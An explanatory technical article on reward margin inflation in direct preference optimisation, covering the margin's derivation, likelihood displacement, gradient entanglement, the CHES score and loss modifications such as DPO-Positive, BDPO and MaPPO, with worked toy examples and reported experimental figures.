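# Reward margin inflation in offline preference optimisation, and how it is told apart from real improvement

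## What is the reward margin, and what is it meant to measure?

Offline preference optimisation is a family of methods for adjusting a language or image model to people's preferences. The model learns only from a fixed set of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two outputs, one labelled "chosen" because a person or another model preferred it, and the other labelled "rejected". "Offline" means that the model generates no new outputs during training.

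The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. In an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. DPO uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that RLHF needs four models in memory at once, and DPO two.

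DPO has no separate reward model, so people who run it track the reward margin, which DPO computes as it trains the model. The margin roughly measures how far training has shifted the model towards the chosen outputs relative to the rejected ones. DPO's loss falls as the margin widens, so the margin normally grows during training. That growth sometimes reflects real improvement, but the margin can also widen while the model's own outputs stay the same or get worse. Telling these cases apart requires knowing exactly how the margin is defined.

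### From preference pairs to a loss

DPO involves two models. The policy is the model in training. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy's starting point.

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output is the product of these token probabilities. Such products are tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An output of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

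The KL divergence is a standard measure of the distance between the policy and the reference model. It is the average, over outputs that the policy generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy moves away.

DPO also needs an assumption about how preferences arise. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Suppose that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y), its reward. Then the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

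P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. Only the difference between the rewards affects the probability, and the derivation depends on this.

The starting point is the same goal as in RLHF: find a policy that earns a high average reward without straying far from the reference model. In symbols, maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the constant β (beta) sets the price of straying. Write π for the policy and π₀ for the reference model. The policy that solves this problem is

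π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

In words, take the reference model's probabilities, scale up the outputs with high reward, and divide by a normalising constant Z(x) so that everything adds up to one. (To see why this is the solution, rewrite the goal as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the right-hand side. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest when the two sides are equal.) Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless in practice. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

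r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the implicit reward of an output. The second depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both outputs in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward margin:

m = β log [π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x)] − β log [π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)].

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the reward margin is m, the probability that a person prefers the chosen output is σ(m). DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible by minimising its loss, which is the average of −log σ(m) over the pairs.

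The derivation of DPO starts with a reward and finds the best policy for it, while training works in reverse, taking the current policy and treating it as the best one for *some* reward. Such a reward always exists mathematically, so the margin is always a difference in some reward. The algebra doesn't guarantee that this reward reflects people's actual preferences.

Beta also affects how large a change in probability a given margin represents. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for beta. At a beta of 0.5, a margin of 1.1 means that the odds of the chosen output against the rejected one are 9 times what they were in the reference model. At a beta of 0.1, the same margin means a factor of about 60,000. If each output is 200 tokens long, a shift of under 3% in each token's probability is enough to produce that factor.

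### The margin as log-odds

If the Bradley-Terry model holds and the implicit reward is right, the margin is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the chosen output. A margin of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance of that preference, a margin of 1.1 to 75%, and a margin of 4 to 98%. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair starts at 0 and the loss starts at log 2, about 0.693. Xiao and colleagues describe the logistic function of a reward difference as the model's confidence that the chosen output is the preferred one.

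An accurate margin would therefore give a testable prediction of how often annotators agree with the label. If new annotators judged all the pairs with a margin near 1.1, about three in four should agree with the label. There is some support for this reading in separate preference models, which are used only to score outputs. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) cites a 2022 result in which the accuracy of such models roughly followed the logistic curve, for sizes from 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ parameters. A policy's implicit reward is different and needs to be tested separately.

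Even an accurate margin would measure how much people agree on which response is better, not how much better it is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one response is preferred, not how strongly it is preferred. If two summaries differ only in one obvious typo, nearly everyone will pick the clean one, so the correct margin is large even though the improvement is small.

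The correct margin also depends on how the preference pairs were built. A common method is to sample N outputs for each prompt and keep the best one as the chosen output. *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) shows that with such data, the margins of the target reward (the reward the data implies) grow linearly with N, and grow faster for two outputs with many others ranked between them. So the correct margin between the same two outputs can be narrow in one dataset and wide in another.

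### What a training run records

The current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists four reward metrics that the software logs during training: the average implicit reward of the chosen outputs, the average implicit reward of the rejected outputs, the average margin between them, and reward accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen output has the higher implicit reward. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, written for a different training tool, names the same four, along with the loss, as the key metrics.

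People watch the reward margin during training largely because it takes almost no extra computation. To compute the loss, the software already needs the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to both stored outputs, and it can calculate the margin from those. Evaluating what the model generates takes much more work. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used benchmarks including AlpacaEval 2, with 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, with 500. The trained model has to write a new answer to every question, and GPT-4 Turbo has to compare each one with a baseline answer, so few teams would run these benchmarks every hundred training steps.

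The margin is the difference between the two rewards, so it does not show whether each one is positive or negative. A margin of 2 can come from a chosen reward of +1 and a rejected reward of −1, or from −3 and −5. In the second case, the policy gives both outputs less probability than the reference model does.

Reward accuracy also measures change from the reference model, so a pair can count as correct even when the policy is still more likely to produce the rejected output. Suppose the rejected output is a thousand times as likely as the chosen one under the reference model, and training cuts that ratio to ten. The margin is positive, although the rejected output is still ten times as likely. In practice, Meng and colleagues found that among the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, almost half had a chosen output with a lower average log-probability per token than the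 rejected one.

### Other margins, other scales

The literature uses "margin" for at least two further quantities.

A target margin is a constant in some losses that specifies how wide the reward margin should become. Meng and colleagues subtract this constant, γ (gamma), from the reward margin m inside the logistic function, giving the loss −log σ(m − γ). The developer chooses the target margin but measures the reward margin. The target can still depend on the measured margin. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats a narrow reward margin as a sign that a pair is ambiguous, and raises the target for pairs whose margin is already wide. This also raises the target for pairs whose margin is wide for a bad reason.

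A score gap is the difference in quality between the two outputs in a pair, as recorded in the data before any training. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with a question about relieving work stress. Advice to go hiking at the weekend scores 0.9, advice to stretch during breaks scores 0.8, and advice to drink more alcohol scores 0.1. The score gap is therefore 0.1 between the hiking and stretching answers, and 0.8 between the hiking and alcohol answers. The scores can come from a reward model or from people. Amini and colleagues mention that people may choose from grades ranging from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". In Amini and colleagues' method, each pair's score gap determines its target margin.

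*Less is More* (2025) reports that the correlation between the score gap and the reward margin is "notably weak". However, the reward margins from two models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly with each other, so the margins carry some information that the external scores do not. Sometimes the implicit reward is the better guide. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) describes a pair whose labels were reversed. The wrong answer, labelled chosen, had an implicit reward of −8.9, and the correct answer, labelled rejected, had −3.4. The implicit reward therefore ranked the answers correctly, with a margin of −5.5. DPO's loss would still push that margin up, and on such a pair a higher margin means the model has moved towards the wrong answer.

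Then there is the matter of units. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, gives a general definition of the margin as the score of the preferred output minus the score of the other, and each method supplies its own score:

| Method | Score of one output | Reference model | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β × log of the probability ratio, policy to reference | yes | whole sequence |
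| IPO | log of the same ratio, without β | yes | whole sequence |
| SimPO | β × average log-probability | no | per token |
| ORPO | log-odds of the average token likelihood | no | per token |

The table uses Meng and colleagues' formulas. They recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, far above the usual values for DPO, because SimPO divides the log-probability of an answer by its length. For 200-token answers, the same shift in log-probability adds ten times as much to the margin under DPO with a beta of 0.1 as under SimPO with a beta of 2.

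Papers on the same method also define the margin differently. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes beta in what it calls the "implicit margin", while *Less is More* and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* define the implicit reward without it. With a beta of 0.1, a margin of 20 under the definition without beta is a margin of 2 under the usual one. The numbers may not match even within one log. The sample output in Thinking Machines' guide shows a chosen reward of 0.0536 and a rejected reward of 0.0322, which differ by 0.0215, but it reports a margin of 0.0021. That is a tenth of the difference, possibly because the software multiplied by a beta of 0.1 one extra time. The logged loss of 0.684 fits the larger figure, since an average margin of 0.0021 would give a loss of at least 0.692. Margins from different papers therefore can't be compared until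 someone has checked the formulas, and a margin can be read as log-odds only on the scale that the loss uses.

### Margin inflation

Whatever its scale, the margin is computed on stored outputs, while users care about the quality of the outputs the model will generate next. The two sets of outputs may differ greatly even before training, since public preference datasets often contain text from other models. Meng and colleagues reduced this difference in some of their experiments by having the starting model write five answers per prompt and pairing the best with the worst. But those answers came from the model as it was before training, and its outputs change as it trains.

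As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. A is good (quality 1), B is mediocre (0.5) and C is useless (0). The data contains a single pair, with A chosen and B rejected, and beta is 1.

| | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Reward margin | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0.600 |
| Policy 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.700 |
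| Policy 2 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.1 | 0.525 |

Both policies have the same margin, the same loss and a reward accuracy of 100%. However, the first is better than the reference model and the second is worse, because it produces the useless answer twice as often. The margin does not include C because C is not in the data, and a real language model can produce an enormous number of responses that are also missing from the data.

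Margin inflation is growth in the reward margin without a matching gain in the quality of what the model generates, as with the second policy. The phrase is not an established term. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses "over-optimisation" for cases where a proxy measure keeps improving after true quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Other papers discuss unbounded margins, or likelihood displacement, in which the chosen output loses probability to other outputs. These concepts overlap but are not the same. In the toy example, the margin was inflated even though the chosen answer became more likely, so there was no likelihood displacement.

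## How can the margin widen while the preferred answer becomes less likely?

The reward margin widens whenever the rejected output loses more log-probability than the chosen one, even if both lose some. Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that the reference model gives both outputs in a pair a log-probability of −100. Training could produce either of these policies:

| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | Loss |
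|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −80 | −120 | +2 | −2 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Policy B | −130 | −170 | −3 | −7 | 4 | 0.018 |

The two policies have the same margin and the same loss. But policy A makes the chosen output about 500 million times more likely than under the reference model, while policy B makes it about 10 trillion times less likely.

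The rejected share tells them apart. It is the part of the margin's growth that comes from lowering the rejected output (a descriptive term, like "margin inflation"):

rejected share = fall in log π(rejected) / [fall in log π(rejected) + rise in log π(chosen)].

For policy A the share is 20 / (20 + 20), or 50%. For policy B the chosen output fell by 30, so the share is 70 / (70 − 30), or 175%. A share above 100% means that the chosen output fell too. Beta cancels out of the formula, so shares can be compared between runs that used different betas.

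Real training runs can look like policy B. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a small language model (355 million parameters), on 100 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences and recorded the average log-probabilities during training. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, reports log-probabilities for an instruction-tuned model before and after DPO, and after MaPPO, a variant of DPO that gives the rejected output less weight. The shares in the last column are calculated from the figures in both papers.

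| Run | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Rejected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, epoch 1 to 100 | −247.2 to −280.5 | −258.9 to −334.5 | 11.7 to 54.0 | 179% |
| GPT-2 Medium, epoch 100 to 1,000 | −280.5 to −308.3 | −334.5 to −436.9 | 54.0 to 128.6 | 137% |
| Lan, DPO | −14.3 to −121.5 | −43.4 to −443.2 | 29.1 to 321.7 | 137% |
| Lan, MaPPO | −14.3 to −10.4 | −43.4 to −321.1 | 29.1 to 310.7 | 99% |

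The GPT-2 figures start after the first epoch (one pass over the training data), so they leave out the earliest changes. The training also ran for a thousand epochs, far more than people normally use for DPO, but most of the drop in the chosen output's likelihood had happened by epoch 100.

Lan's last two rows are close to a real example of policies A and B. DPO and MaPPO widened the gap by similar amounts (293 and 282), but the chosen output became more than 10⁴⁶ times less likely under DPO and slightly more likely under MaPPO. Lan illustrates the problem with a question about how long a printer needs for 200 pages at 17 pages per minute. Both answers in the pair correctly say 12 minutes, and a reward model scores them 0.95 and 0.91. The rejected answer has almost nothing wrong with it, yet DPO's loss still falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

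### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible outputs sum to one, so if both outputs in a pair become less likely, other outputs must become more likely. DPO's loss doesn't depend on which ones. If training multiplies the probabilities of both outputs in the pair by the same factor, their ratio stays the same, and so do the margin and the loss. For example, policy B gives both outputs e^(−50) times the probability that policy A does.

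The data leave most of the policy undetermined. With one pair per prompt, the loss depends on a single number for each prompt, the log of the ratio between two probabilities, but the policy has to distribute probability over a vast number of outputs. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, illustrate this with one prompt and three possible answers. The dataset contains two contradictory labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. The total loss is −log σ(m) − log σ(−m), which is lowest when the margin m is zero. If the reference model gives the first two answers equal probability, every policy that keeps them equal reaches this minimum. These policies include one that splits all its probability between the first two answers and one that gives nearly all its probability to the third, which is in neither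 comparison.

In this example, the loss has a minimum at a finite margin because the labels contradict each other. With consistent labels, it would keep falling as the margin grew. In either case, the loss doesn't depend on the probabilities the policy assigns to answers outside the pair.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried this with a small neural network that moves through a tree, choosing one of three branches at each step, much as a language model chooses each token. They first trained it to imitate three paths, then on a single preference between two of them. They tested DPO and two other offline methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same margin. All three tended to move a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the preference pair. The DPO results were noisy, and in one run the chosen path kept much of its probability. One would expect this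 if the loss permits many solutions and the details of each run determine which one the network reaches.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) report a similar result for a real language model in *Rethinking DPO*. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected outputs declined steadily under DPO.

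### Why the two outputs move together

The loss allows the chosen output to become less likely, but that doesn't explain why this happens so often, even though each DPO step includes a push to make that output more likely. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to what they call gradient entanglement. Pushing down the probability of the rejected output also changes the probability of the chosen one, because both depend on the same parameters.

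The gradient of an output's log-probability is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how the log-probability responds to a small change in each parameter. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen output and g₋ for that of the rejected output. A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by C(g₊ − g₋), where C is a positive number (the learning rate times β times σ(−m)). To a first approximation, the log-probabilities then change as follows:

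change in log π(chosen) ≈ C(‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋)

change in log π(rejected) ≈ C(g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²)

Here ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient, and g₊·g₋ is the inner product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point in similar directions. Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g₊ − g₋‖², which is never negative. So a small enough step never narrows the gap, whatever happens to the two outputs separately. The inner product determines which of three outcomes occurs:

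| Condition | Chosen output | Rejected output |
|---|---|---|
| g₊·g₋ is below both ‖g₊‖² and ‖g₋‖² | rises | falls |
| g₊·g₋ lies between ‖g₊‖² and a larger ‖g₋‖² | falls | falls further |
| g₊·g₋ lies between ‖g₋‖² and a larger ‖g₊‖² | rises further | rises |

For example, let ‖g₊‖² be 1, ‖g₋‖² be 4 and the inner product be 1.5. The chosen log-probability falls by 0.5C and the rejected one falls by 2.5C, so the gap grows by 2C. The rejected share is 125%, because the fall in the rejected log-probability is 1.25 times the growth in the gap.

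Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected output often had the larger gradient, which makes the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs more likely to fall together than to rise together. But in their experiments with TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, the two mostly fell together in a run with Llama-3 8B and mostly rose together in a run with Mistral 7B. A joint rise that widens the margin may also be unwelcome, because if the rejected outputs are unsafe answers, the model becomes more likely to give them.

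The inner product tends to be large when the outputs share many tokens. For example, the answers "Positive sentiment based on my judgement" and "Negative sentiment based on my judgement" differ only in their first word, so DPO pushes the same later tokens up in one context and down in another that is nearly identical. The gradient for a token shrinks as its probability approaches one, and Yuan and colleagues assume that the model already gives the shared tokens higher probability after the chosen answer's first word, which makes the upward push weaker. Under this assumption, they show that each shared token after the first word becomes less likely in the chosen answer, and the total drop grows with the length of the shared ending.

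In one test, researchers trained GPT-2 Small to label the sentiment of tweets, using answers in several formats. When the answer was the single word "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely. When both answers continued with the same words after the label, the chosen answer became less likely, and a longer shared ending led to a larger fall. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while the gradients for some of the shared words were almost parallel between the two answers.

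However, the measured inner products in the runs with shared endings did not cross the threshold at which the chosen answer's probability should start to fall. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. The experiment therefore supports the link between shared tokens and falling probability better than it supports the exact threshold.

A related explanation is the squeezing effect, in which preferred responses become less likely. According to Sasaki and Sato, Ren and Sutherland characterised it in 2025 using a linear approximation of DPO training. Softmax, which language models use to turn token scores into probabilities, makes such a fall easy to produce. When a gradient step on the scores lowers one token's log-probability, it raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gains the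 most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size 1 pushes down only the last one. The new probabilities are about 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The second token lost almost a third of its probability, although nothing pushed it down directly. If the second token is the chosen one and DPO pushes it up at the same position, this effect cancels out. But once the two outputs have diverged, the later tokens of the rejected output follow different text, so the chosen output provides no matching upward push there.

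### When the probability goes to the opposite answer

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for such falls in the chosen output's probability. It calls the displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, models had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

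| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space; several forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

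The largest fall, in the first row, was benign because a user would still read the same answer. Pairs with similar meanings caused problems. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Every other token's score then rises or falls according to how well its vector lines up with that difference. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from the other can remove much of what they share, including the negative meaning. What remains may line up with unrelated words or with "Yes".

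Yuan and colleagues proved that the chosen token's probability rises when answers are a single token, but their proof freezes the hidden embeddings and trains only the model's last layer. The analysis by Razin and colleagues lets the hidden embeddings change. DPO normally updates the whole network, so the proof doesn't rule out the falls in the table.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a score to predict which pairs will cause displacement. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen output, and H₋ the same sum for the rejected output. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

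CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖².

A higher CHES score means that the model represents the two outputs more similarly, and that the probability of the chosen output is likely to fall further. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for a fall in that probability, but uses hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It also takes much less compute, because it needs only one pass of the model over the data and no training. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, which CHES simplifies by setting them all to one.

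Despite this, CHES predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues trained each of several models separately on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs at five levels of CHES. The higher a group's score, the further the likelihood of its chosen outputs fell, without exception. In the groups with low scores, the chosen outputs became more likely. Neither the edit distance between the two outputs, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, nor the similarity of their final hidden embeddings predicted displacement. CHES tends to be high when the rejected output is longer than the chosen one, so filtering data by the score may also filter it by length. For filtering, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version.

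They then showed the practical danger by training models to refuse unsafe requests. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, each generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen output. Otherwise, a reward model selected it. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

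DPO training on these pairs made the models refuse less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, and it fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The loss fell as usual, so a developer watching only the training curves would have seen a normal run. The only goal of the training was to make the models refuse, so the result can't be a compromise between safety and helpfulness.

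When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling as it did with the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again. Filtering by score mostly removed pairs in which both responses were refusals or neither was, so removing such pairs by their labels might achieve much of the same effect. Training on either of these two types alone also made the refusal rate fall. These results come from small models and a single narrow task.

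### Why a falling likelihood can be harmless

Razin and colleagues themselves note that DPO often improves performance on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. Building on earlier work, Rafailov and colleagues reply more mathematically that, under the standard procedure, we should expect the chosen reward to fall whenever the policy changes.

Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the chosen outputs before running DPO. If this works well, the chosen outputs look roughly like samples from the reference model π₀. The average of log(π/π₀) over samples from π₀ is, by definition, minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy. Multiplying by beta gives

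average chosen reward ≈ −β · KL(π₀ ‖ π).

(This KL divergence averages over the reference model's outputs, whereas the one in DPO's derivation averages over the policy's outputs.) The average chosen reward therefore starts at zero and has to fall as soon as the policy changes, whether the change is good or bad.

The better policy in the earlier three-answer example moved the good answer from 40% to 60% and the mediocre one from 40% to 20%. Its average log-ratio over samples from the reference model is 0.4 × log(1.5) + 0.4 × log(0.5), or about −0.115, so the improvement itself lowers the average log-probability of the old model's outputs.

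Rafailov and colleagues checked this on summaries by plotting win rates against the fall in the chosen reward on held-out data. Win rates first rose as the chosen reward fell, and dropped only after the fall passed a certain size. They conclude that some decrease may be necessary for improvement.

The reply does show that a falling chosen likelihood is weak evidence of harm on its own. But it assumes that the chosen outputs resemble samples from the reference model, which may not be true when another model wrote them. It also concerns fresh samples from the reference model. On a fixed training set, a policy can raise the likelihood of all the recorded chosen outputs at the expense of unrecorded ones, as happened with the low-CHES groups. Most importantly, the formula measures how far the policy has moved, not which outputs gained probability. In the refusal experiment, the model itself had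 written the chosen outputs, so the assumption roughly held and a fall in their likelihood was to be expected, but the refusal rate still collapsed.

### Remedies that hold up the chosen output

Several methods change the loss so that it distinguishes policy A from policy B. If r₊ and r₋ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected outputs, DPO's loss on a pair is −log σ(r₊ − r₋).

The most direct remedy adds a likelihood term for the chosen output. The loss becomes −log σ(r₊ − r₋) − α log π(chosen), where α sets the weight of the extra term. RPO is one such method. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, methods with this kind of term consistently raised the chosen log-probability. According to their analysis, though, giving the chosen output more weight makes it harder to lower the rejected output's probability when the gradients for the two outputs are similar.

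The weight α is hard to set. Cho and colleagues point out that the total push on the chosen output is βσ(−m) + α. With common settings (β of 0.1 and α of 1), the likelihood term is at least ten times as strong as DPO's own push. By the time the margin reaches 4, it is more than 500 times as strong, and training amounts to imitating the chosen outputs. In their run with the small Qwen model, the method drove the probability of the chosen outputs towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference model. With α at 0.1 or below, their loss plots show the same weakness as DPO's.

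DPO-Positive adds a penalty to the DPO loss only when the chosen output's probability falls below its starting level. The loss is −log σ(r₊ − r₋ − λ max(0, −r₊)), where λ sets the size of the penalty, and it is identical to DPO's as long as the chosen reward r₊ is positive. Because the penalty is inside the same logistic function as the margin, a further fall in the rejected output's probability can offset it. With λ at 1, policy B's loss rises from 0.018 to 0.313, but lowering the rejected output's log-probability from −170 to −200 brings it back to 0.018. With a larger λ, the rejected output's probability has to fall further to offset the penalty, but it still can. In a toy task, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive stopped the chosen outputs from becoming less likely but hardly raised their probability, and that it still favoured some outputs outside the data. It did better on the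 Qwen model, where the chosen outputs became more likely and the policy stayed close to the reference.

Cho and colleagues propose Bounded DPO (BDPO), which limits how much the loss can fall by making the rejected output less likely. In the margin, BDPO replaces the policy's probability for the rejected output with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities, λπ + (1 − λ)π₀. The mixture can't drop below (1 − λ) times the reference model's probability, so with λ at 0.5 the rejected output can add at most β log 2 to the margin. Beyond that limit, the margin can grow only if the chosen output becomes more likely. For a single preference pair, they prove that the chosen output keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its original probability if the loss falls at every step.

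MaPPO scales down the rejected reward instead. Its loss is −log σ(r₊ − Δr₋), where Δ is the gap between the scores a reward model gives the two outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the two correct printer answers, Δ would be 0.04, so the rejected reward would have almost no effect on the loss.

Applied to the two policies from the start of this section, the losses are:

| Method | Policy A | Policy B |
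|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| DPO with a likelihood term (α = 1) | 80.018 | 130.018 |
| DPO-Positive (λ = 1) | 0.018 | 0.313 |
| BDPO (λ = 0.5) | 0.119 | 2.983 |
| MaPPO (Δ = 0.04) | 0.118 | 2.784 |

Other methods constrain each output's reward as well as the difference between the two. SPPO uses a squared error to pull the chosen output's reward towards a positive target and the rejected output's towards a negative one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the chosen outputs became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) has a similar aim. Yuan and colleagues also propose keeping the loss unchanged and dividing each gradient by its norm before subtracting one from the other. To a first approximation, the chosen output then can't become less likely and the rejected output can't become more likely, however similar the two gradients are.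 Dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the output, as SimPO does, is not enough, since the average log-probabilities of both outputs still fell together in Yuan and colleagues' SimPO run.

How much these changes improve the finished model is less clear. Cho and colleagues compared four of the methods on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (higher is better):

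| | DPO | DPO with a likelihood term | DPO-Positive | BDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

They ran each configuration once, and no method beats DPO by more than 2.5 points. Both older remedies also score below DPO in one of the three rows. Gains this small fit the view that displacement does limited harm on general instruction data. Lan reports much larger gains for MaPPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard was 45.5% with DPO and 59.2% with MaPPO. But MaPPO also feeds the reward model's scores into the loss, so some of that gain may come from the extra information about quality rather than from keeping the chosen output likely. Displacement did serious damage in the refusal experiment. Adding a likelihood term prevented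 the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by removing the pairs that caused it.

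## Why does the training loss keep rewarding a wider margin?

DPO's loss on a pair with reward margin m is −log σ(m), which has no minimum. A wider margin always gives a lower loss, so training keeps pushing the margin wider, though more weakly as it grows.

The slope of the loss is −σ(−m), so σ(−m) acts as a weight on the pair's update. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this weight is the probability that a person would prefer the rejected output. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.119 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0009 at 7. A pair with a margin of 7 therefore has about 1/550 of the weight it had at the start, but its update still points towards a wider margin.

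The smaller beta is, the further the policy has to move before the gradient weight fades. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in SimPO, where a large beta implicitly filters the training data because pairs that the model already separates well drop out of training sooner. When the average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.5, the gradient is almost zero with a beta of 10 but still active with a beta of 5.

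### A lower loss from scale alone

The loss can also fall without any change in how the policy ranks outputs. For any policy π, the policy with probabilities proportional to π²/π₀ has implicit rewards twice as large, apart from a constant for each prompt that cancels out of the margin. Every margin doubles, but the order of the outputs and the reward accuracy stay the same. For a pair with a margin of 2, the loss drops from 0.127 to 0.018.

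The effect on quality depends on what the policy had already learned. In the earlier example with a good answer A, a mediocre answer B and a useless answer C, two policies had the same margin but different quality. Doubling their implicit rewards gives:

| | A | B | C | Margin | Loss | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.700 |
| Policy 1, doubled | 75% | 8% | 17% | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.792 |
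| Policy 2 | 45% | 15% | 40% | 1.1 | 0.288 | 0.525 |
| Policy 2, doubled | 37% | 4% | 59% | 2.2 | 0.105 | 0.392 |

Doubling exaggerates whatever training has already done, so it makes a good policy better and a bad one worse, but the loss falls by the same amount in both cases.

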